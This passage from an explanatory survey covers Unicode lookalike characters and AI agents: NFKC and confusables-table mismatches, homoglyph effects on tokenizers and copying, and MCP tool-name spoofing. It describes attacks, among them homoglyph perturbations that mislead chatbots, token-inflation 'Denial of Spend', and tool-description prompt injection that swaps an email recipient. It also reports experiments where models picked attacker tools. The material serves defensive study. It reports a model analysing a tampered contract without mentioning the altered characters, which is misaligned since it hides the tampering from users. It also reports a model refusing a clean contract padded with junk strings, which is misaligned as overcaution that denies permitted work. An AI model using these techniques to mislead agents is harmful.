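Normalization can even create a vulnerability if software applies it inconsistently. paultendo recounts how attackers took over Spotify accounts in 2013. An attacker registered a copy of someone's username in small raised capitals. After an update to a programming library, Spotify's conversion function turned such a name into ordinary capitals the first time it ran and into lowercase letters the second time. As a result, a password reset for the attacker's account applied to the victim's account instead. A safe conversion changes nothing when a program runs it again on its own output. The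 confusables table now has this property, but versions before 7.0 sometimes lacked it.

### Thirty-one disagreements

Many systems use both NFKC and the confusables table, which map a few characters differently. For example, the long s, "ſ", is an old form of "s", so NFKC turns it into "s", but it looks like an "f", so its prototype in the confusables table is "f".

In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo counted such conflicts using Unicode 16 data. The 31 characters are the long s, 16 styled versions of the capital "I", and seven styled versions each of the digits 0 and 1. For instance, NFKC converts a bold mathematical "I" to a plain "I", but the table gives it the prototype "l" because of its shape. The corrections in version 18 may have changed the total slightly.

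paultendo first called these table entries wrong, but withdrew that claim in a later post, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. The entries are correct for the table's purpose, which is to test whether characters look alike. They make no difference in a system that applies NFKC first, because NFKC replaces the characters before the test begins.

The order of the steps still matters. Suppose a user called `steve` exists and someone tries to register `ſteve`. If the system applies NFKC first, the new name becomes `steve`, which matches the existing name. If it computes a skeleton directly, it gets `fteve` and finds no clash.

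paultendo argues that nothing dangerous follows, since the long s triggers a flag in either case. That holds for a system that rejects any name containing a confusable character. It doesn't hold for one that only looks for existing names with the same skeleton, which would accept `ſteve`. Few people would mistake the name for `steve` on screen, so the likelier harm comes later, if another program applies NFKC to the accepted name and ends up with the existing user's. UTS #39's own profile prevents this, because it restricts every character that cannot survive NFKC. The gap opens when a developer adopts the skeleton test without the profile.

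Such partial adoption appears to be common. paultendo surveyed twelve systems, counting UTS #39 itself as one. Five apply NFD before looking up characters in the table, as UTS #39 prescribes, and four apply no normalization. Two keep normalization and the lookalike check as separate stages. The twelfth, the Rust compiler, uses NFC. Its developers rejected NFKC because mathematicians want to use two forms of the letter pi as separate names, and NFKC would merge them.

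Normalization can also vary within one language. Python applies NFKC to names in source code, but paultendo notes that Python doesn't normalize a name supplied as text when a program uses it to look up a function or module. A check that assumes one behaviour can fail where the other applies.

### How complete is the table?

By paultendo's count, the confusables table had about 6,565 entries in Unicode 16. About 1,400 of them map a character to a single Latin letter or digit that it resembles. NFKC normalization already handles more than half of those characters but leaves the other 605 unchanged, including the Cyrillic "а".

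The size of the table is a poor guide to its coverage. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the editors removed many lines for version 18 that the skeleton test could never use, because step 1 always splits up the characters in question. They also corrected some entries and added others from a large backlog of public suggestions, so the table may have improved even if it became shorter.

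#### Fonts

Whether two characters look alike depends on the font. The people who built the table collected candidates from programs that searched fonts for shared shapes, from volunteers at companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft, and from native speakers of various languages. They examined the candidates in common fonts, especially those that operating systems use for menus and address bars, and removed pairs that always looked different at ordinary sizes. The Unicode Consortium says that confusability "cannot be an exact science". Some remaining pairs look alike in only some fonts, and an application with an unusual font may have lookalikes that the table doesn't list.

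Unicode gave priority to characters that the General Security Profile allows, since an attacker can use those in the most places. It has given less attention to scripts in limited use.

The list has also drawn complaints about errors in the other direction. The developer of libu8ident, a library that checks names in C and C++ programs, called the list "extremely buggy", as paultendo reports, and needed at least seven manual exceptions for ASCII characters and twelve for Greek.

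#### The 793 further pairs

In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo searched for missing entries. The search covered 23,317 letters and numerals that were not in the table, excluding Chinese characters and Korean letters. A program drew each character in the 230 fonts installed on a computer and compared the images with those of the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9. It scored each pair for similarity, where 1 means that the images are identical, and 793 pairs scored 0.7 or higher.

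The table clearly has gaps, but 793 is an overestimate. Two thirds of the pairs scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and only 21 reached 0.95. Nearly half involve simple vertical strokes that resemble "l", "i" or "j". The developer did not test the pairs on people, so the threshold of 0.7 does not correspond to any measured rate of mistakes. When the developer scored 1,418 pairs already in the official table, only 49 reached that threshold. Either most official pairs are less deceptive than their inclusion suggests, or the score does not capture resemblances that people notice.

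The method also favoured high scores. For a character that appeared only in a specialist font, the program searched 74 images of each Latin letter and scored the character against the most similar one. On a real screen, the Latin letters would appear in whatever font the application used.

It isn't clear how many of the 793 characters an attacker could put in a name. The search covered every character Unicode classes as a letter or number, which is a much broader set than the profile's Allowed set. Many of the characters it found come from ancient scripts such as Gothic and Nabataean, and a system that applies the profile rejects those before any comparison. paultendo doesn't report how many of the pairs would remain.

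On the other hand, the search may have missed some confusable characters, because the computer had no font for 10,762 of the candidates, almost half, and the program could not compare them. These characters are probably a small risk on a computer with similar fonts, which would show an empty box instead, but a device with more fonts might display them properly.

The Unicode Consortium built the table from font comparisons and volunteers' lists as well as compatibility mappings, so the post's explanation that the gaps come from the table's origin in normalization data is mistaken. The developer, paultendo, publishes namespace-guard, a free library that detects confusable names and is due to include the new pairs. paultendo therefore has an interest in showing that the official table falls short, but the code and results are public, and anyone can rerun the comparison.

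#### How quickly new entries arrive

The editors accept suggestions from the public, but slowly. The entries that the Unicode Consortium's working group added in 2026 include pairs that David Corbett had proposed in 2018 and 2019. The group had given these pairs the highest priority because the profile allows both characters in each pair. Most involve South and Southeast Asian scripts such as Sinhala, Khmer and Lao, so they help people who read those languages but do little to protect English names.

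The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced in May that the table would undergo "significant revisions", while the text of UTS #39 hardly changed. Version 18 of the main standard followed in September. Applications continue to use the old table to compare names until their developers update the library that contains it.

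## What does a language model do with a confusable string?

Unicode's checks work on characters, but most language models receive numbered tokens that a tokenizer produces from the text. A single Cyrillic "а" changes those numbers, though recent models usually still understand the altered word. However, an agent must also reproduce names in its tool calls, and models don't always copy text exactly.

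### How one letter changes the tokens

Most language models today use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens, as *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains. (This is not the Zheng who registered the "apple" lookalike.) To build the tokenizer, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats the merging step many thousands of times. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so common words become one or a few tokens.

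Suppose a tiny tokenizer has learned only six merges. The table shows how they apply to `example` and to the same word with a Cyrillic "а", whose two bytes are D0 and B0.

| Merge | `example` | `exаmple` (Cyrillic "а") |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | e · x · a · m · p · l · e | e · x · D0 · B0 · m · p · l · e |
| e + x | ex · a · m · p · l · e | ex · D0 · B0 · m · p · l · e |
| a + m | ex · am · p · l · e | No change |
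| p + l | ex · am · pl · e | ex · D0 · B0 · m · pl · e |
| pl + e | ex · am · ple | ex · D0 · B0 · m · ple |
| am + ple | ex · ample | No change |
| ex + ample | example | No change |

The ordinary word becomes one token and the lookalike becomes five. A real tokenizer trained on enough Russian text would also merge D0 and B0, leaving four. Lookalikes within ASCII break merges too. The string `examp1e` has the same number of bytes as `example`, but the merge of "p" and "l" no longer applies.

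Replacing one letter can break up a whole word into different tokens, so a few substitutions can change many of a text's tokens. paultendo's *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface* cites a measurement by Creo and Pudasaini, who replaced 10% of the characters in a text with homoglyphs and found that 70% of the resulting tokens differed.

The model looks up a separate list of numbers for each token, and nothing in this step records what the letters look like. If a model treats the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as similar, it must have learned to do so during training.

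### Which tokenizers normalize text?

Some tokenizers normalize text before splitting it. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, list what 14 widely used ones do:

| Normalization | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o, GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Tekken, BLOOM, Comma, mBERT, ByT5 |
| NFC | Qwen 3, Aya |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | XGLM |

paultendo adds GPT-5 and Llama 2 to the group with none. Anthropic has published no details of its tokenizers since Claude 3, according to the same post. paultendo thinks they probably don't normalize either, but this is a guess, and their behaviour is best treated as unknown. Neither list covers the leading models of late 2026.

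For the Cyrillic "а" these differences hardly matter, since no normalization form changes it. They matter more for styled letters, many of which XGLM's tokenizer converts to ordinary ones before the model receives them. This made XGLM by far the best of the 14 at questions written in styled Unicode characters. Its accuracy fell by 11% relative to its usual level, compared with an average of 53%. But Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the conversion also prevents the tokenizer from representing or generating such characters faithfully. A model with this tokenizer could not copy a full-width name into a tool call.

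NFC causes a milder version of the same problem. If a file name contains a "u" followed by a separate combining mark, the model receives a single "ü" and will probably write that. A program that compares bytes may then fail to find the file.

### Do models still understand the text?

paultendo expected lookalikes to make models misread contracts, and in 2026 ran a test of this. As paultendo reports in *The new DDoS*, it involved more than 130 calls to four models: GPT-5.2, the cheaper GPT-5.2-instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The documents were two contracts and a set of hospital discharge instructions, all written for the test. There were eight types of attack, from single replaced letters to wholesale substitution.

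In one contract, paultendo altered words whose loss would reverse the meaning of a clause, such as the "not" in "shall not be limited to the total fees paid". GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 interpreted all of these words correctly in every run. They still read the clause about fees correctly when lookalikes replaced 57% of the contract's lowercase letters. They also interpreted all 28 uses of "not" correctly in the discharge instructions.

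This is good evidence that a few odd letters don't stop a strong model from understanding ordinary prose, but the test used only three documents, with three to five runs of most versions. The runs used a setting that makes a model give much the same answer each time, so five runs are weaker evidence than five different contracts would be. The main result covers only two of the four models. Haiku 4.5 found just 10 of the 23 clauses in an unaltered contract, so it was a poor test subject, and the post gives no separate results for GPT-5.2-instant.

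Two results complicate the claim of no degradation. With three letters replaced, Sonnet 4.6 named an average of 22 of the 30 terms that created financial risk, down from about 26 in the clean contract. The drop may well be noise, because Sonnet named 28 with twelve letters replaced. Sonnet also refused to analyse a clean contract surrounded by meaningless strings of lookalike characters.

The post recommends paultendo's own detection library, but its main finding weakens the case for the library, since a model that can understand text despite lookalike characters has less need of it. Paultendo's interest in the library is more relevant to the post's warnings about cost and undetected tampering.

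#### Broken tokens alone do moderate harm

A lookalike replaces a character and also breaks up the tokens around it. Zheng and colleagues isolated the second effect by leaving every character unchanged and splitting the words into unusual tokens. They tested three models on 20 standard benchmarks, and the table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
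|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

paultendo quotes the 93.4% as the study's general result and calls it conservative. It is in fact the best of three, and the weakest model lost more than a quarter of its performance. The ranking does support paultendo's broader point, because the models that were better to begin with also coped better with the strange splits. All three are small models by current standards.

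Splitting a word into smaller tokens can even help a model with the word's spelling. Llama-3.1-8B counted the letters in a word correctly 73.5% of the time when each letter was its own token, compared with 66.5% under normal tokenization. A lookalike character that breaks a familiar word into more tokens may therefore make the word's spelling easier for a model to check, if something prompts the model to do so.

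The tolerance for strange tokens comes from instruction tuning. Models that had only learned to continue text treated the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, producing words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Models that had also learned to follow instructions answered in normal spelling. Users want this in an answer, but the same habit might lead a model to correct the spelling of a name that it should have copied.

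Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, identical except for their tokenizers, and asked them simple questions such as the capital of France. Homoglyphs in the English questions reduced accuracy by an average of 11% relative to its usual level. The loss ranged from 3% to 28% depending on the tokenizer, but these differences rest on few answers because there were only 40 basic English questions. None of the five training languages uses Cyrillic, which may have made the substitutions harder for these models than for commercial ones.

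#### When substitutions do defeat a model

In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) looked for homework questions that a student could read but a chatbot would get wrong. Simple substitutions in textbook questions mostly didn't work, because ChatGPT and Gemini recognised the question and restored the original text. In one case they did so even though nearly every character was a lookalike.

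Other substitutions eventually led the models to answer each of 69 text-only discrete mathematics questions incorrectly. The researchers needed an average of 1.5 attempts per question with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini. In their examples, the model often missed a detail that a person could read, and solved the familiar textbook problem instead.

These numbers are not failure rates, because the researchers kept trying until a version worked, up to 12 times for one question. They also changed the questions in other ways and don't say which versions of ChatGPT and Gemini they used. The smallest number of replaced characters they report is zero, which suggests that at least one question made a model fail without any lookalikes. Still, the examples show that a substitution can make a model answer a different question from the one asked, usually without a warning.

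The two tests probably gave different results because the context reveals more about the unreadable text in one than in the other. As paultendo notes, the clause "shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid" has only one coherent reading in a contract, so a model can fill the gap. A detail in a mathematics problem could have many values, so a model that can't read it has to guess. The textbook version was a reasonable guess, but it was wrong in this case.

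Names resemble the mathematical details more than the contract clause, because nothing in a sentence like "Send the report to steve" determines whether the account is `steve` or a lookalike. paultendo makes a similar distinction to explain why lookalikes did cause failures in a study of stock headlines, where a model had to match company names to stocks.

Keyword filters can miss text that a model still understands, because they look for exact strings.

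### What do the extra tokens cost?

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and confusable text uses more tokens, so it costs more to process even when the model understands it. In paultendo's test, replacing 57% of the lowercase letters in the contract increased its length from 881 tokens to 4,567 for GPT-5.2 and from 975 to 5,209 for Sonnet 4.6, which raised the price of processing it about fivefold. Altering only 16 words raised the price by 9% or 10%.

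paultendo calls this a "Denial of Spend" attack and imagines a contract-review service whose bill quintuples while its traffic looks normal. A long contract might also no longer fit into the amount of text that a model can take in at once.

The arithmetic is right, but the scenario is close to a worst case. It requires lookalikes for most letters in the document, and paultendo used a set matched to one font. The measured increase also applies only to the text the model reads, not to the answer it writes, which costs money too. Anyone who can submit documents to such a service could run up a similar bill with longer ones, although the operator would notice those more easily. Lookalikes in a single tool name or web address add a few tokens.

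### Silent correction

A model that correctly understands text containing lookalike characters may not mention them. When paultendo asked for a review of the contract with 16 altered words, GPT-5.2 analyzed it correctly in all five runs but never said the text was odd. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the strange characters in four of five runs.

When paultendo asked directly whether the document contained non-standard characters or signs of manipulation, both models found every type of substitution. The question was leading, and paultendo reports no false-alarm rate for clean documents, so it is hard to say how useful the answers would be in practice. But it seems that GPT-5.2 didn't mention the substitutions during the review because of the task it was given, not because it couldn't detect them.

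Silent correction leaves the confusable characters in the document. A lawyer who reads the model's summary will assume the contract is normal, and may then search it for "liability" and find nothing. If an agent passes the document to another program, that program also receives the confusable characters.

### Understanding a name is not checking it

A person who reads "exаmple" in a sentence only needs to know which word the writer meant, but an agent about to connect to a website needs to know whether that exact string belongs to the organisation the user has in mind. A model that is better at recovering the intended word has less need to detect that the string is a different one. paultendo's results are good, but they only concern how well models recover the meaning.

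What happens next depends on what the model writes in its tool call. It might silently replace the lookalike with the ordinary spelling, or it might copy the string unchanged. Either can be harmful, depending on where the string came from:

| String in the model's input | If the model writes the ordinary spelling | If the model copies the string exactly |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's lookalike of a trusted name | The call goes to the trusted target, and nobody learns about the lookalike | The call goes to the attacker |
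| A genuine name with an unusual spelling | The call fails, or reaches whoever holds the ordinary spelling | The call goes to the right target |

Copying the string exactly is better than rewriting it, even though it sends the call to the attacker in the first case. Software can inspect an exact copy and block it. If the model rewrites names, security checks on the incoming text and the outgoing call will examine different strings, and the record of the call won't show what the agent received. Rewriting also protects the user only by luck, since the model hasn't verified that the ordinary spelling is the right one.

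### How exactly do models copy?

Models often miscopy long, random strings. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for exact copies of strings that resembled cryptographic keys. Qwen3-8B copied 67% of them correctly, Qwen3-4B 54% and Ministral-8B 43%. In one failure, the model changed a capital "P" in the middle of a key to lowercase but copied everything around it correctly.

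The researchers traced such errors to the way a model chooses its next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and in this experiment it always wrote the one with the highest. Zhang and colleagues calculated a margin for each step of the copy:

margin = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

The margin was large for most tokens that the model copied correctly. When the model wrote a wrong token in the middle of a string, the correct token had typically scored only slightly lower. The researchers then built an add-on that learns to adjust the margin in these close cases. With it, the three models copied between 75% and 100% of the keys exactly. The models evidently contained most of the information needed to copy the keys, but the ordinary way of choosing tokens lost some of it.

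A familiar spelling could plausibly win such a close contest against a lookalike, but the experiment didn't test this.

Larger models make copying errors too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 56% of contract clauses exactly, although that task also required it to find the right clause and stop in the right place. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and on lists of measurements. All three failed to copy a substantial share of these inputs, and their accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%.

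Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings. They suspect that models copy by finding an earlier passage that matches the last few tokens and writing whatever came next. This shortcut goes wrong when the same passage occurs several times. The two-symbol sequences were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. Tool names and web addresses are much shorter and rarely as repetitive, so models presumably copy them far more reliably. None of these experiments tested a short name with one Cyrillic letter, the case that matters most here.

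#### Copying from a picture

Some agents work from screenshots. If the font draws the Cyrillic "а" exactly like the Latin "a", neither the model nor a person looking at the screen can see the difference.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words in 1,455 English, Chinese and Korean documents, turned the pages into images, and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. Some of the alterations replaced letters with similar-looking ones. Traditional text-recognition programs, which work character by character, mostly transcribed what was there. Many vision-language models restored the original words instead, even though the changes were visible.

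The researchers examined one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in more detail and found that it rewrote up to 10% of altered words of four to six characters, but none of those with eight or more. Many account and tool names are four to six characters long, although the model may be less likely to restore a name that isn't an ordinary word.

Models differ in how often they correct unusual spellings. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash never restored a scrambled English word to its original spelling. A single model can also be inconsistent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, reports that Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". A developer therefore can't rely on a model either to correct unusual spellings or to preserve them.

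#### Copying in real tool calls

Coding agents provide some evidence from everyday use, because their editing tools often require the model to quote the text it wants to replace. Sweep, a company that makes a coding agent, reports in *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* that about 13% of editing calls failed in its product, compared with under 1% of calls to tools that read files or search. In 77% of the failures, or about one in ten editing calls, the quoted text was not in the file. Not all of these were copying errors, since the file had sometimes changed after the agent read it.

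Some of the mismatches involve lookalikes that nobody planted. A model sometimes writes curly quotation marks where a file has straight ones, as finisky describes in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*. The editing tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first looks for an exact match. If there is none, it converts the quotation marks in both the file and the model's text to one form and tries again. The developer Armin Ronacher also found "Unicode repairs" for malformed tool calls in Claude Code. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its models in a similar environment, where they would learn which mistakes the software tolerates.

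This tolerance is sensible for quotation marks in a file the user has already chosen. It would be dangerous for names, because software that treated similar letters as equal when looking up a tool or account could conflate two that belong to different people. Strict lookup is still risky when an agent miscopies a name. If an agent misquotes a line of code, the edit usually fails and the agent can try again. A miscopied name fails safely only if nobody has registered that spelling. If an attacker has registered it, the lookup returns the attacker's tool or account.

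## Can a lookalike name redirect a tool call?

For a lookalike tool name to mislead an agent, a server has to offer it, the client has to accept it, and the model has to choose it. The first two steps are governed by naming rules, which are looser than they appear. Researchers have tested the third step mostly with exact copies of a tool's name, and their results give some idea of what a lookalike might do.

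### A recommendation about characters

Under the 25 November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), tool names SHOULD be 1 to 128 characters long, contain only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and be unique within a server. In internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside if they have a good reason and understand the consequences. A server that offers `get_weаther` with a Cyrillic "а" therefore goes against the recommendation, but neither the server nor a client that accepts the name breaks the protocol.

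The rule was mainly for compatibility, and any protection against Cyrillic letters is a side effect. Model Context Protocol's *specify format for tool names*, the proposal behind the rule, based the permitted characters on patterns that major clients such as VS Code and Claude already used, and excluded spaces and commas to avoid parsing problems. It also allowed forward slashes and limited names to 64 characters, but the final version changed both.

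The July 2026 revision kept the wording about characters and added the note, described earlier, about two servers that offer tools with the same name. It is much stricter about another part of a tool's definition. A server can now ask clients to copy certain call arguments into the headers of a web request. If the server's instruction to copy them is malformed, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients that connect over the web to leave the tool out of their list. The protocol therefore already has a way to exclude badly defined tools, but doesn't apply it to badly named ones.

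### Where a Cyrillic letter would get through

The official Python kit for the Model Context Protocol logs a warning before registering a tool with a forbidden character in its name, but the warning would not help many people. Going by the published code, the message for `get_weаther` would list "а" as an invalid character and then list the letters a to z as allowed, which someone who had never heard of lookalikes might take for a bug. The server logs the warning when it registers its tools, so in an attack it would presumably appear in the attacker's own log.

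The next step is the web request that carries the call, with the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists as a new requirement. Headers can safely carry only ASCII, so the client must convert any other name into Base64, an encoding that represents arbitrary bytes with ASCII characters. The two spellings produce these headers:

| Tool name | Header |
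|---|---|
| `get_weather` | `Mcp-Name: get_weather` |
| `get_weаther` (Cyrillic "а") | `Mcp-Name: =?base64?Z2V0X3dl0LB0aGVy?=` |

Like Punycode in a browser, the encoded header makes the difference obvious to anyone who sees it. The server must decode the header and reject the request if it doesn't match the name in the body. This check catches a request that gives a gateway one name and the server another, but not a lookalike, because the header and the body both contain the Cyrillic letter.

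Companies that run models can impose their own rules on tool names. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes OpenAI's pattern for tool names, which allows only ASCII letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, and not the dots that the protocol permits. Another user quotes an error message rejecting a 66-character name because the maximum was 64. These are users' reports, not official documentation, but the error message shows that OpenAI enforced at least the length limit. If it also enforces the pattern, it will reject any name containing a Cyrillic letter.

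| Stage | What happens to a Cyrillic letter in a tool name |
|---|---|
| Protocol specification | Discouraged, but not forbidden |
| Official Python kit | Logs a warning and registers the tool |
| Web request to the server | Encodes the name and sends it |
| OpenAI's interface, as users describe it | Rejects the name |

A Cyrillic letter would therefore probably fail with an OpenAI model, but could pass where neither the client nor the model's provider adds a check to the protocol's rule. The client can change this outcome by renaming tools before it sends them to the model. A client that supports several providers may have to do this, because `admin.tools.list`, one of the specification's examples of a valid name, doesn't fit OpenAI's reported pattern. If the client replaced a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one when renaming a tool, it would turn a detectable lookalike into an exact duplicate.

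### What the rule leaves open

Even if every client enforced the naming rule, an attacker could still use several kinds of misleading identifier:

- **Lookalikes within ASCII.** `examp1e`, with the digit 1, satisfies the rule. Names are also case-sensitive under the specification, so two tools can have names that differ only in a capital letter.
- **Identical tool names on different servers, and the names of the servers themselves.** The rule covers neither.
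- **Titles, descriptions and icons.** The server supplies all three, and a user may pay more attention to a familiar icon than to the tool's name.
- **Arguments.** A tool called `send_email` can have a perfectly ordinary name while the call contains the wrong recipient.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* demonstrated a version of the last problem. The researchers put a misleading instruction in the description of one tool. Without ever calling that tool, the model replaced the recipient of an email with the attacker's address when it called a different one. This was prompt injection, and it worked because the host applications didn't check the arguments that the model wrote. A confusable recipient could get through for the same reason.

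Identical tool names have already caused failures by accident. Fenner's *agent*, a change to the code editor Zed, fixed an error that made requests fail whenever two servers registered tools with the same name. Zed now puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, but its interface still shows the name that the server supplied, so a person who looks only at the tool names can't tell the two tools apart. An attacker can copy the prefix if the server reports its own name, but not if the user names each server when connecting it.

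### The MCP-38 entry on homographs

A homograph is a lookalike name. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, March 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, lists homograph attacks as one of five examples under "Tool Shadowing / Name Spoofing". It describes them in one line about Unicode characters that look identical to ASCII ones.

The catalogue's inclusion of homographs does not show that they work against agents. Shen and colleagues kept a threat only if they found documentation that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice, but they applied this test to each of the 38 categories, not to every example within them. The support for this category comes from work on similar names in general, including MCP Security Bench, whose published example adds "_v1" to a tool's name. The entry gives no success rate for homographs, and its three attack scenarios all use ordinary ASCII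 names.

The entry also conflates visual similarity with similarity in meaning. Its example of "visually similar" names is `generate_support_incident` and `create_support_ticket`, which look clearly different but have similar meanings, so a defence that compares letter shapes would not flag them. Another entry gives a better visual example with the server names `google-drive-connector` and `google_drive_connector`, which differ only in punctuation.

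The experiment on tool-provider misbinding shows that a model's decision to call a tool depends on more than the tool's description. This contradicts another claim by Shen and colleagues, that a model decides solely by the description.

### Testing names, descriptions and input formats separately

Anbiaee and colleagues connected an agent to a legitimate server and an attacker's server, each offering one tool. The legitimate tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, had the description "Fetch a dataset and store it in the destination" and took a dataset and a destination as its inputs. The researchers never changed it. They varied three features of the attacker's tool:

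- The name was either identical to the legitimate one or unrelated to it.
- The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or rewritten to describe the same task with added claims of authority, such as official approval.
- The input format was either compatible, meaning that it accepted the same dataset and destination, or incompatible.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. In each condition, the researchers gave every model ten differently worded requests, five times each, for 50 trials per model. Five of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. In every trial the model either chose one of the tools or asked the user for clarification.

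The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool. If a model sometimes asked for clarification, the figure in brackets is the share of trials in which it did. The codes are from the original study.

| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C04: unrelated name, copied description, compatible inputs | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
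| C06: unrelated name, claims of authority, compatible inputs | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% (56%) | 0% (22%) |
| C07: same name, unrelated description, incompatible inputs | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% (20%) | 0% (2%) |
| C08: same name, unrelated description, compatible inputs | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% (22%) | 0% (22%) |
| C09: same name, copied description, incompatible inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (46%) | 0% (22%) |
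| C10: same name, copied description, compatible inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% (16%) | 6% (94%) |
| C11: same name, claims of authority, incompatible inputs | 4% | 18% | 56% | 2% (52%) | 0% (24%) |
| C12: same name, claims of authority, compatible inputs | 96% | 100% | 100% | 70% (30%) | 26% (74%) |

In the other four conditions, all with unrelated names, every model chose the legitimate tool every time.

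#### What the name contributes

The models selected the attacker's tool in only 0% to 2% of trials when an identical name was the only lure (C07), so they evidently use more than the name to select a tool.

The name still mattered a great deal when combined with the other features. The attacker's tools in C04 and C10 had the same copied description and compatible inputs, and differed only in name. With an unrelated name, four of the five models never chose the attacker's tool. With the legitimate name, the rate of choosing it rose from 0% to 100% for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max, from 0% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by about 74 percentage points on average across the five models.

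Anbiaee and colleagues put more emphasis on the input format, which had a similarly large effect. Changing only the inputs from incompatible (C09) to compatible (C10) raised the average from 0% to 78%. In C09, no model ever chose the attacker's tool even though it had a perfect copy of the description, so descriptions alone don't determine which tool a model chooses.

In C10 almost nothing distinguishes the two tools, so a model that picked at random would choose each about half the time. Something else must have favoured the attacker's tool to produce the figures of 100%, perhaps its position in the list or the way the client handled two identical names. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If list order was responsible, reversing it might have given the legitimate tool most of the calls. The result is strong evidence that these models can't identify the intended provider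 from the metadata, but weaker evidence that an attacker would succeed every time in another setup.

The three models that scored 100% chose the attacker's tool in all 50 trials, even in the 25 where the user had stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. A model can hardly act on such a request when nothing it is given reliably shows who provides each tool.

#### Asking the user

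In C10, Claude Sonnet 5 instead asked for clarification in 94% of trials and chose the attacker's tool in 6%. Asking is safer than silently choosing the wrong tool, particularly if the tool can move money or delete files.

If the agent asks the user to choose between lookalike tools, the user needs information that the name can't provide. A question like "Which `data_fetch_and_store` do you want?" is useful only if the application also shows which server offers each tool. An agent that runs without supervision may have nobody to ask, in which case the task stops.

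In C12, claims of authority in the attacker's description affected Claude and Gemini differently. They raised Claude's rate of choosing the attacker's tool from 6% to 26% but lowered Gemini's from 84% to 70%.

#### Consistent mistakes

The researchers also measured how consistently a model chose the same provider. They compared the four consecutive pairs in five runs of one request, and counted a pair as stable if the model chose a tool in both runs and both tools came from the same provider. In C10, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 had perfect stability scores because they chose the attacker every time. Claude scored zero because it kept asking questions instead of choosing a tool. A developer who selected a model by this score would therefore have preferred the three that chose the attacker.

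### How an unrelated name can succeed

C06 shows that an attacker doesn't always need a similar name. The attacker's tool name had no connection to datasets or storage, but the tool took compatible inputs, and its description covered the same task and claimed some form of approval. DeepSeek V3 chose it in half of the trials. Gemini chose it in 42%, asked for clarification in 56%, and went straight to the legitimate tool in only one trial out of 50.

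Claims of authority had no effect when the name was unrelated and the inputs were incompatible. They seem to work by making a usable tool look preferable. In C04, where the attacker's tool was equally usable but had only the copied description, the four models other than DeepSeek never chose it.

Anbiaee and colleagues repeated C06 with five different unrelated names, running 250 trials per model. GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's tool in about 25% of trials on average, up from 4% in the main experiment, but its rate ranged from zero with one name to a substantial share with another. DeepSeek averaged about 70%, Qwen's rate hardly changed, and Claude still never chose the attacker's tool. All five names were supposed to be equally irrelevant to the task, so testing only one lookalike could easily give a misleading figure for lookalikes in general.

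Rewording the description made less difference. Across five versions, GPT-5.4 averaged about 4% and DeepSeek about 51%, close to their original results.

### Evidence on nearly identical names

One part of the study did include similar names. It gave the attacker three, five or ten tools instead of one, and the extra tools had "near-collision" names where the setup didn't permit exact duplicates. Adding tools sometimes led to more mistakes. When the tools had the copied description but incompatible inputs, GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 0% with one tool to 34% with ten. Claude never chose an attacker's tool in that condition, but with ten of them it asked for clarification every time.

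Other results went the opposite way. With an unrelated description and compatible inputs, DeepSeek's rate fell from 28% to 0% as the number of tools grew. These figures don't isolate the effect of the similar names, because the number of tools changed at the same time.

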